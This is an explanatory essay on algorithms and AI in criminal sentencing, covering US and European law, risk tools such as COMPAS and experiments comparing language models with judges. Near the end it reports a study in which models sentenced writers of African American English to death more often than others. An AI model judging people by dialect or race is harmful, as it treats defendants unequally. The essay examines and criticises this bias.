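Congress ordered the federal sentencing guidelines in 1984, after complaints that similar offenders got very different sentences from different judges. A judge calculated an offence level from 1 to 43, adding points for facts such as the amount of drugs or the use of a gun, then put the defendant in one of six criminal history categories. The level and the category together gave a range in months, and for long sentences the top of the range was usually about 25% above the bottom. The judge still chose a sentence within the range, so the decision was not quite automated.

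A jury convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute it. Given that verdict and his criminal record, his sentencing range was 210 to 262 months. At the sentencing hearing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings, which no jury had made, raised the bottom of the range to 360 months. The judge sentenced Booker to 30 years, at least eight years more than the original range allowed.

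In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. A different majority of the justices then fixed the violation by making the guidelines advisory. The New York Times reported that no party had proposed this remedy, and that the Justice Department feared sentencing disparities might increase. Huq notes that disparities did increase.

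In *Booker*, the Court objected to judges finding the facts that raised a defendant's sentencing range, not to the binding sentencing table itself. Congress could have kept the table binding if juries had found every such fact. A program that calculated prison terms from a jury's findings would raise no problem under *Booker*, although *Woodson* would stop a state from using one to make death sentences automatic.

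Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, so the guidelines became a decision aid. According to *Booker Rules*, a law-review article, the vast majority of federal judges think advisory guidelines work better than binding ones or none. Judges have an interest in a system that gives them more power, but the article also reports support from prosecutors and defence lawyers, whose aims usually conflict.

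### Two courts that let judges see risk scores

An Indiana judge sentenced 20-year-old Anthony Malenchik to six years, two of them suspended, for receiving stolen property as a habitual offender. The presentence report included two scores. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers subjects such as criminal history, work, family and attitudes, put him in its high-risk category. His score on a questionnaire called the SASSI indicated that he was probably dependent on alcohol or drugs. The judge mentioned both scores when explaining the sentence, and Malenchik appealed.

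In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the defendant argued that the scores were unreliable, and that his family troubles, finances and social circumstances should never count against him. The Indiana Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It thought the research on the tools was strong enough, and noted that state law already required presentence reports to describe a defendant's family and economic situation. A defendant could also bring evidence against a score.

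But the court did not let the scores set the length of a sentence. The LSI-R's own manual says the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". For many of its questions, a probation officer must judge how much "need for improvement" the offender has, and a judge who heard the evidence might answer differently. The court therefore held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance. A judge may use it to decide how someone serves a sentence, including the terms of probation, the treatment and whether to suspend some of the prison time. The court left the weight it deserves to "the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges".

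The length of a sentence is hard to separate from the way someone serves it, because the way he serves it can change how long he spends in prison. Suppose two men each get six years, and a judge suspends two of those years for the man with the low score but not for the man with the high score. The second man spends two more years in prison because of his score on a questionnaire, even though their sentences are equally long.

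The same day, the court took up the appeal of a man convicted of child molesting. He complained that the trial judge had not treated his fairly low LSI-R score as mitigating, according to *J.S. v. State* (2010), a summary from the Indiana Office of Court Services. *Malenchik* does not allow a score to be used as a mitigating factor either, although a defendant may still cite a low score when he asks for a suspended sentence.

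The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a less transparent tool, COMPAS, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea deal still allowed the judge to take the shooting charges into account, and he found the prosecution's version more credible. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The presentence report warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

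Loomis claimed that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees, in three ways.

Loomis first argued that Northpointe's secrecy about its method violated a defendant's right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers in it, such as the one recording 12 previous arrests. Checking the answers could catch clerical mistakes but not a bad formula. If Loomis had proved that he had only 11 arrests, he would still not have known whether the correction changed his score.

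He also claimed a right to an individual sentence rather than one based on how similar people behave. The court agreed that letting COMPAS determine a sentence would raise this problem, but thought that considering a score along with other evidence could help a judge fit the sentence to the person.

Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took his sex into account, though the two sides disagreed about how. The court accepted that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool that left this out would misclassify both. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

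The court upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do. They may not use a risk score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe his sentence is. Nor may a score be the determining factor in whether he can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report that includes COMPAS scores has to warn the judge that:

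- Northpointe has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors or calculates its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
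- Northpointe developed it to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

The court meant these warnings to change with the evidence. The fourth is a reason for caution based on difficulty, because a good Wisconsin study would allow officials to remove it. The court justified the limit on severity by the other purposes of sentencing, such as retribution and deterrence, which even a perfect forecast would not measure. That reason would apply to a fine as well as a prison term, so it doesn't depend on the stakes either.

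The limits are also hard to apply. The court lets judges use COMPAS to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, but not to put high-risk offenders in. If a judge diverts everyone with a low score, the others go to prison partly because their scores were higher.

The judge who sentenced Loomis had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation, which seems close to what the limits forbid. The court accepted the sentence because the judge later said, at a hearing on whether to overturn it, that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Any other answer would have helped Loomis, and nobody can check what the judge would have done without the score. In fairness to the court, Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

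Two justices who agreed with the result had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also wrote that the court had refused a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A trial judge with a five-item warning is unlikely to learn more about how the tool works than the state's highest court did.

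### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Because the right depends on the decision's effects, a company cannot avoid the rule by proving that its software is more accurate than its staff.

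The word "solely" is a weakness because a lender could try to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommended. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The EU court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would owe the applicant the protection of Article 22, because SCHUFA would claim that it had made no decision and the bank would claim that a person had made it.

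Sentencing falls under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The SCHUFA reasoning would seem to apply to Article 11, because it also uses the word "solely". If so, a European court that nearly always followed a risk score could not rely on the judge's signature to show that its decisions were not solely automated. But a national legislature could still authorise automated decisions and let defendants request human intervention afterwards, when they might already be in prison.

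France goes further. Since 1978 its data-protection law has forbidden courts to base any decision that assesses a person's behaviour on automated processing that profiles their personality. For many other decisions, the law only forbids using such processing as the sole basis. A French judge who gave a personality score real weight would therefore seem to break the law even if she also gave reasons of her own. The ban covers small fines as well as long prison terms and makes no exception for accurate profiles, so it depends on the kind of judgment a court is making rather than on stakes or difficulty.

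The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly requires human oversight instead of banning machine advice. It does ban using AI to predict, solely from a person's profile or personality traits, that they will commit a crime. Tools that help judges establish facts or apply the law are allowed but classed as "high-risk", as are many tools that help police assess the risk of reoffending. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

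The AI Act reflects both kinds of reason. Its list of high-risk uses is based on the stakes, while the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, which suggests that a more reliable system should need less oversight. The high-risk duties do not bind courts yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

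The European approach has spread. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents from around the world, 20 of which restrict or regulate "solely" automated decisions. Kenya, Mauritius, Argentina and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but protect the people affected. Canada requires a person to make the final decision in its federal agencies whenever the likely impact is high.

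### Laws and guidance that require a human judge

Virginia has one of the clearest American statutes. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision on pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. It forbids any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The governor approved it on 2 April 2025, and it took effect that July, according to the bill tracker BillSponsor. The law covers any system that analyses data to produce recommendations or predictions, a definition broad enough to include a simple points table such as the PSA.

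Delegate Cliff Hayes, who introduced the bill, gave difficulty-based reasons for it. In WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025), he warned of over-reliance on tools that are often biased and lack transparency. But the law would also apply to an unbiased, fully transparent tool, because its scope depends on the type of decision. All the listed types can affect someone's liberty.

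The bill also changed on its way through the legislature. The House version, summarised in VPAP's *HB1642* (2025), would have stopped officials from using a tool's output as the "sole basis" for a decision, but the final text dropped that phrase. Isaac Taylor's Judge Joe, who always imposes the sentence that his program recommends, would have violated the House version. Under the final text, he could correctly argue that a human decision-maker was involved. But the law also requires that a human "made" the decision, and a strict judge might reply that Joe had not really done so. Courts may not settle the question for some time, because the statute lets defendants raise only objections that the law already permits. Louisiana has taken the opposite course by letting a risk score alone rule out parole.

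International bodies have mostly issued non-binding advice. In December 2025, UNESCO published *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* to strengthen "human-led justice". The guidelines' 15 principles include human oversight and auditability (Digital Watch, *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*, 2025). The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted guidelines on generative AI for courts the same month.

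Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that people have a right to a human judge. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal" but does not mention humans, presumably because nobody then imagined an alternative. The word "independent" gives her claim some support. A government that wants harsher sentences has to pressure or replace many judges, whereas a ministry that controlled a sentencing program could change every future sentence with one update. That danger would remain even if the program made no mistakes. But it is a reason to keep the program out of the ministry's control, and an independent court could perhaps control it instead.

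In 2025, India's Kerala High Court adopted a policy that forbids district judges from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. They may still use approved tools for other work. Such a rule is hard to enforce when a judge can ask a chatbot about a case from her own phone.

### What AI developers allow

A court that uses a commercial large language model also has to follow the developer's terms. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits customers from using its models to make decisions about sentencing, parole or parole eligibility. For legal advice to consumers, it instead requires a qualified professional to review the output before anyone relies on it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted a policy in October 2025 that forbids automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that include law, law enforcement and migration.

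A judge who asked a model to propose a sentence and then checked it would satisfy OpenAI's rule but might break Anthropic's if the model had in effect determined the sentence. Neither company's rule makes an exception for models that outperform judges, so both resemble stake-based rules. The companies may also have practical motives, such as avoiding bad publicity if their chatbot sent an innocent person to prison.

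These terms give defendants little protection. The developer can suspend a customer who breaks them, but a prisoner who suspects that a model wrote his sentence is not a party to the contract. The terms also don't apply to a court that runs another organisation's freely available model on its own computers.

### When review is more than a signature

Judge Joe is a useful test of the other rules too.

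| Rule | Type | Could Joe comply? | Would the reason lapse if machines erred less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive | ban with exceptions | doubtful, if the SCHUFA reasoning applies | no |
| French data-protection law | ban | no, if the program profiles personality | no |
| AI Act, Article 14 | human oversight | probably, if he is trained and able to override | partly |
| Virginia's statute | human decision | arguably | not on its wording |
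| *Loomis* | permission with warnings | no, because the score determines the sentence | partly |

Regulators have tried to prevent perfunctory review by requiring that it be "meaningful". European data-protection authorities want oversight to be more than a "token gesture". None of the policies that Green examined defines "meaningful" precisely, but he finds three common elements: reviewers must understand how the system works, be able to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice. In practice, reviewers need authority, information, time and an incentive to use them.

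Authority is the easiest to grant, and nearly every court that uses risk scores already grants it. Information is harder to provide because a judge needs to know what the tool leaves out as well as what it concludes, and a secret formula makes that difficult. Many judges also lack basic training. The law firm OlarteMoure, in *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*, cites figures showing that 44% of surveyed judicial staff use AI tools, while only 9% have had AI training. Even if everyone with training uses the tools, about four in five users have had none.

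A judge who hears 40 bail cases in four hours has six minutes for each. If comparing a score with the file takes 15 minutes, she could check only 16 of the 40, even if she did nothing else.

The incentive is the condition that the laws most often neglect. Let q be the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the tool is wrong. Let G be the credit she gets for correcting a mistake, B the blame she gets for a bad override, and e the effort of writing one up. If she thinks only of herself, she overrides when q × G > (1 − q) × B + e, which rearranges to

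q > (e + B) / (G + B).

Suppose the effort is negligible and the blame for a bad override is nine times the credit for a good one. She will then override only if she is more than 90% sure that the tool is wrong. If she cared only about getting a yes-or-no decision right, and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, she would override whenever she was more than 50% sure. Bail judges face something like the first situation. If a judge releases a man with a high score and he kills someone, the public hears about it, but nobody can prove that a man she detained would have done no harm.

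Override rates can be a misleading measure of human review because they don't show whether the overrides are correct. Some regulators suggest checking them, on the theory that a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the system is approving its decisions without scrutiny. Suppose a tool makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. One reviewer overrides 30 decisions, all of them mistakes, so 20 mistakes remain. Another overrides 100 decisions at random, which on average corrects five mistakes and creates 95 new ones, for a total of 140. The second reviewer looks more independent, but defendants would be better off with no reviewer. Planting known errors in practice cases and counting how many each reviewer catches would be more informative.

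### Green's case against relying on human review

Green thinks better definitions will not fix these policies. He argues that the policies are based on the assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which most of the evidence contradicts. In his reading of the research, people often follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations of a tool's output can make them trust it even when it is wrong. Agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

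Green's second argument is that human review makes bad tools look safe. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more objective than people and answer every criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. Austria's employment service did roughly this when it advertised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, while calling it a mere second opinion. The reviewer also takes the blame when something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that sold the system more responsible than the officers who used it.

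He also thinks that the *Loomis* court contradicted itself, because a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence.

The court's requirement that other factors "independently support" a sentence is coherent if it means only that the sentence must be defensible without the COMPAS score. Factors can support a sentence without being enough to make a judge choose it. For example, a burglar's record might justify anything from two to five years. If a high score moves a judge from two years to five, the record still supports the sentence, and she can cite it as a factor other than COMPAS. The score can therefore add three years to someone's sentence while the judge complies with that part of the ruling.

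Green wants the main check on an algorithm to come before an agency adopts it, but he would not let algorithms decide alone. An agency that wanted to use one for a high-stakes decision would have to publish a report showing that the tool is suitable and that any proposed human review works. It would test the tool first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has to approve new surveillance technology. The agency would also keep monitoring how officials used the tool. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became.

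For uses that are not banned, Green bases the choice between people and algorithms on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is very trustworthy, he would leave it mostly or entirely to the algorithm. If it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide. In between, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. High stakes raise the standard of proof an algorithm must meet, but they do not by themselves require a person to be involved. This view fits the defibrillator example better than it fits Article 22, which would restrict a grave automated decision even if it needed no discretion.

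One reply to Green is that reviewers have jobs other than catching errors. In 2023, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American law professors, listed nine roles for a "human in the loop", including giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. A judge who never improved on a program's forecasts might still be useful in some of these roles. But this reply does not justify most existing policies, because a reviewer who has six minutes for a case and does not know how the tool works cannot give honest reasons for the result either.

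Johann Laux, a legal scholar who wrote about the AI Act in 2023, argues that because the people who oversee AI can be unreliable, institutions should supervise them better, for example by having groups make some decisions and letting courts review them. This is compatible with much of Green's proposal. It is also more realistic in Europe, where the law already requires reviewers and is unlikely to drop them.

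Green's alternative also has weaknesses. An agency's report could become as much a formality as a reviewer's signature, particularly if the agency writes it after choosing a vendor. Small counties cannot afford to run experiments, and a study from elsewhere may not apply there, since Green himself stresses that officials' behaviour depends on local details. Public approval would not protect people whom the public dislikes, and Thomsen fears the same problem with sentencing programs under political control.

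The hardest question for Green is why the burden of proof falls only on the algorithm. Where good evidence is missing, he would usually leave the decision to people alone, but judges have never had to show that they predict well or treat similar defendants alike. If judges jail more harmless people without a score than with one, requiring proof before every change keeps those people in jail while the studies continue. Green can answer that a flawed tool may repeat one mistake across a whole state, and that an agency that has paid for a tool and trained its staff on it will be reluctant to give it up.

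## Experiments comparing people and machines as judges

Experimenters can give the same case to a judge and a machine and compare the results, which courts never do. Their findings depend heavily on what they count as a right answer. They can check a forecast by seeing whether police later arrested the person again. Judgments about law or punishment have no such check, so researchers who test LLMs have had to use a substitute, such as a legal rule or the average of judges' answers.

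### Predicting who will be arrested again

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that ordinary people predicted reoffending about as well as the commercial tool COMPAS. They recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and guessed whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences as an adult and as a juvenile. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

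Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the design of the earlier experiment had inflated participants' accuracy. Dressel and Farid told participants after every guess whether it was right, which let them learn from the feedback. The descriptions of defendants contained only five facts, all of them useful. And 48% of the defendants were arrested again, so anyone who assumed that about half of all defendants reoffend was already close to the actual rate.

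To test this, Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 forecasts from 645 people. They used four sets of real cases and gave only some participants feedback. Repeating the original conditions gave nearly the original result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The result changed when the task was to predict arrests for violent crime. Only 11% of the defendants were later arrested for violent crime, and COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and only 60% without it, even though they were repeatedly told how rare such arrests were.

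People forecast violent arrests with 60% accuracy, which means 400 wrong forecasts in every 1,000. Only about 110 of every 1,000 defendants had a violent arrest, so even if people missed all of them, the other 290 errors would have been false positives. People therefore wrongly flagged at least 290 of the 890 defendants who had no such arrest, or about a third. COMPAS was 89% accurate, but predicting no violent arrest for every defendant would have been equally accurate.

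Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and tools ranked defendants by risk. They used cases scored with the LSI-R, the questionnaire from *Malenchik*, and gave some participants ten extra facts about matters such as work and drinking. In one set of cases, 9% of defendants went back to prison or jail. The half that participants with the extra facts considered riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The LSI-R's riskiest half contained 74%, and a simple regression's contained 80%. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but hardly improved people's. In another set of cases, where 29% reoffended, the gap was smaller (57% for people, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression).

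The finding about feedback matters most for courts, because judges seldom learn whether their forecasts were right. But the participants were online workers, and judges who have seen thousands of defendants might do better. The participants probably also benefited from descriptions that left out the misleading or irrelevant material that fills a real file.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested how seeing a risk score first affects people's forecasts, which neither of the previous experiments did. Online participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial, and some of them saw a risk score before answering. Those who saw the score made more accurate forecasts than those who didn't, but they were still less accurate than the score alone.

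A person who sees a tool's forecasts can do better than she would alone but still worse than the tool. Suppose a tool gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts right, while a person working alone would get 600 right. If she sees the tool's forecasts and overrides 200 of them, correcting 80 mistakes and spoiling 120 good forecasts, she ends up with 660 right. To beat the tool, she would have to be right in more than half of her overrides, so she would need some idea of when it fails. Green and Chen's participants could not reliably tell how accurate the risk score was, or how accurate they were themselves. The score also tended to raise their estimates for black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

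### Following the law

When an LLM produces a judgment rather than a forecast, researchers need a different way to evaluate it, such as checking whether it followed the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 American federal judges. The subjects decided an appeal in a war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experimenters created four versions of the case by varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which had no legal bearing on the appeal, and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

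Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. The federal judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent, while law students in the same experiment had behaved much like the model. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case, so the size of the effect on judges is uncertain.

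The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. According to Tech.co's *Study*, they explained legal realism, the theory that emotional and social factors influence rulings, and urged the model to think about justice beyond the law. GPT-4o kept following precedent even when they told it to treat sympathetic defendants differently.

A follow-up called *Silicon Formalism* gave GPT-5 a problem that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges, who had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Wyoming courts must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived. They created eight versions by varying which state's court heard the case, where the accident happened and which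 party was more sympathetic. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the follow-up, reports that the judges followed the law in just over half of cases and GPT-5 in all of them. Sympathy had no significant effect on either.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade press, gives the judges' exact figure and the results for six other models:

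| Who decided | First released | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 92% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50% |

The claim that AI follows the law better than judges was false for two models only a few months older than GPT-5, so any citation of an experiment like this should name the model tested.

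A score near 50% can come from guessing or from consistently following the wrong principle. In this experiment, someone who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. Someone who always chose the law that seemed fairer would also be right half the time if they favored the same state's law in every case. The judges were more likely to follow the law when the accident happened in Kansas than in Nebraska. That difference was not statistically significant, but the French account suggests that the judges may have preferred the content of one state's law. The design could not separate the effect of such a preference from the effect of the legal rule.

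The 52% probably understates how often judges would get such a question right at work, where they have law clerks to research it and lawyers to argue about it. GPT-5's result may also be inflated, because the original experiment was already public when OpenAI trained the model.

Posner and Saran do not conclude that the model is the better judge. They define an error as a departure from the law, and in South Dakota the law is a loose standard that gives judges some room to choose. In *Judge AI* they call the apparent weakness of human judges a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also treat GPT-4o's resemblance to students as a clue, arguing that it must be a worse judge than professionals unless students are better ones. Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, found this argument very funny. According to UChicago News, Posner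 made the same point in a 2026 lecture, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

The clue is weaker than it looks because judges differ from students in many ways, including age, political connections and how long ago they were last tested on doctrine. Some of these differences could make judges worse at deciding an appeal. The first argument is better, but the experiment doesn't show that the judges' departures were wise. They were more lenient toward a war crimes defendant when he was described more favorably, and few people would defend a favorable description as a reason to reverse a conviction.

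Posner also doubts whether a model could take over a judge's role at all. He points out that an LLM's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and that it learned law from published opinions, in which judges do not always admit their real motives. In a close case he would still prefer a person: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." GPT-5's perfect score does not address this wish for someone answerable for the decision.

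Sentencing also differs from these two cases because a judge is often legally supposed to respond to the defendant as a person. Under *Woodson*, a court that ignored everything sympathetic about a convicted murderer would break the law. Ignoring sympathy was correct in the war crimes appeal but could be a serious error in a sentencing hearing.

### Staying close to the average sentence

No rule sets the exact sentence for a particular rape, so a study of sentencing needs another benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), from the University of Haifa, uses the sentences that 123 retired judges chose in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and compares them with those chosen by GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The researchers gave the models only the case in some prompts, added worked examples in others, and asked for step-by-step reasoning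 in others.

The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and every model stayed closer to the judges' average than the judges did. According to the study, nobody knows the correct sentence, but the average serves as a minimal standard, and a model that beats that standard must be closer to any plausible correct answer.

That last step does not follow. Suppose five judges sentence the same man to 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they are off that average by 2.4 years on average. A model that always says 9 years is off by only one, so it wins easily. Whether it is closer to the *right* sentence depends on what that is:

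| If the right sentence is | Judges' average error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4.0 years | 5 years |
| 6 years | 2.8 years | 3 years |
| 8 years | 2.4 years | 1 year |
| 10 years | 2.8 years | 1 year |
| 12 years | 4.0 years | 3 years |

The model does better if the judges are about right or too lenient, and worse if they are too harsh. Thomsen, who defends automated sentencing in principle, thinks courts are often far too harsh. If he is right, a machine that reliably gives roughly the usual sentence could be less just than judges who disagree with each other, because at least some of them would be near the right sentence.

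The arithmetic is simplest when errors are squared. If the judges' average is μ and the right sentence is t, then

judges' average squared error = variance of their sentences + (μ − t)².

A program that always answered μ, the judges' average sentence, would have only the second term, the error that judges share, because averaging removes the errors that differ from judge to judge. It would therefore be more accurate than the average judge on any case where judges disagree, even with no means of assessing whether a sentence is just.

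The Haifa result still has value. A defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge he happens to get, and removing that luck would be a gain even if the typical sentence stayed as wrong as before. But the comparison of spread is a little unfair to the judges, because asking one model the same question many times is more like asking one judge many times than like asking 123 people with different careers. A fairer comparison would test whether different models agree with each other.

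*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study from the same university, used real court cases and found that models gave consistent sentences, both across repeated runs of one model and across different models. Their sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had imposed and were about as severe. These results suggest that models could help a lawyer predict a client's sentence, but they are weaker evidence about whether the client deserves it.

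Models do not agree on every legal question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. Each was very consistent, but the advice a client received would have depended almost entirely on which company's product he used. If models disagreed this way about sentencing, courts that bought different models would bring back the disparity that a single model had removed.

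### Rules against justice in the particular case

Suppose a court must reject any appeal that arrives more than 30 days after the verdict, and a prisoner's appeal arrives on day 31 because guards had locked down his wing. Most people would feel some reluctance to reject it, and judges often look for a reading of the rule that lets them hear the appeal, though neither rejecting it nor hearing it is clearly correct.

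In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied conflicts of this kind in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, with GPT-4o and two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the conflicts have no single right answer, Katz and Zamir examined what made the decisions change instead of marking them right or wrong.

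Katz and Zamir found that people balanced the rule against justice, but models did not. A model told to follow the law largely ignored justice in both its decision and its reasoning, and a model told to do justice disregarded the rule. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when prompted to consider sympathy for a party or to predict a judge's decision, but they remained far more rigid than people.

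This fills a gap in *Judge AI*, where GPT-4o seemed unable to stop following rules. Katz and Zamir's evidence suggests that models can stop when told to, but then go too far the other way. Either way, whoever writes the prompt settles the conflict between law and justice in advance for every case. A court administrator who changed "apply the law" to "reach a just result" would make a large change in legal policy, possibly without noticing, for every prisoner whose appeal arrived on day 31.

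A court might not control the whole prompt, because an LLM's developer can give it hidden instructions before the user types anything. Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, discuss these instructions as one possible reason LLMs fail to imitate human jurors.

Katz and Zamir also found much less random variation in the models' decisions than in people's. They think consistency is generally a virtue but has drawbacks. For example, if judges split on late appeals, some prisoners get a hearing, and a higher court that sees both outcomes may decide to fix the rule. But the results would give no sign of a problem with the rule if a single model rejected every late appeal.

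### Changing one detail that should not matter

Researchers can test for bias without knowing the right sentence. They change one detail that should make no difference and check whether the decision changes. If it does, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

In the best-known test of this kind on LLMs, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English or Standard American English without mentioning race. In one task, the models had to sentence the writer to life in prison or death for first-degree murder. They chose death for 27.7% of the writers of African American English and 22.8% of the writers of Standard American English. Models trained on human feedback described black people favourably when asked about them directly, but were still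 biased against the dialect.

The task was highly artificial, since no court would choose between life and death based on a social media post alone. With no facts about the crime, even a weak association between dialect and criminality could change the answer. The same association might matter much less if the model also had a 200-page case file. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023), so the 49 extra death sentences came from systems that no court would buy now.

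Newer models are not necessarily fairer. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested the fairness of a range of LLMs on judicial tasks and found that a model's release date, size and country of origin had no significant effect. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, did affect fairness. Legal accuracy, by contrast, improved within months in *Silicon Formalism*. A court could therefore switch to a model that applies the law much more accurately but treats groups no more equally.

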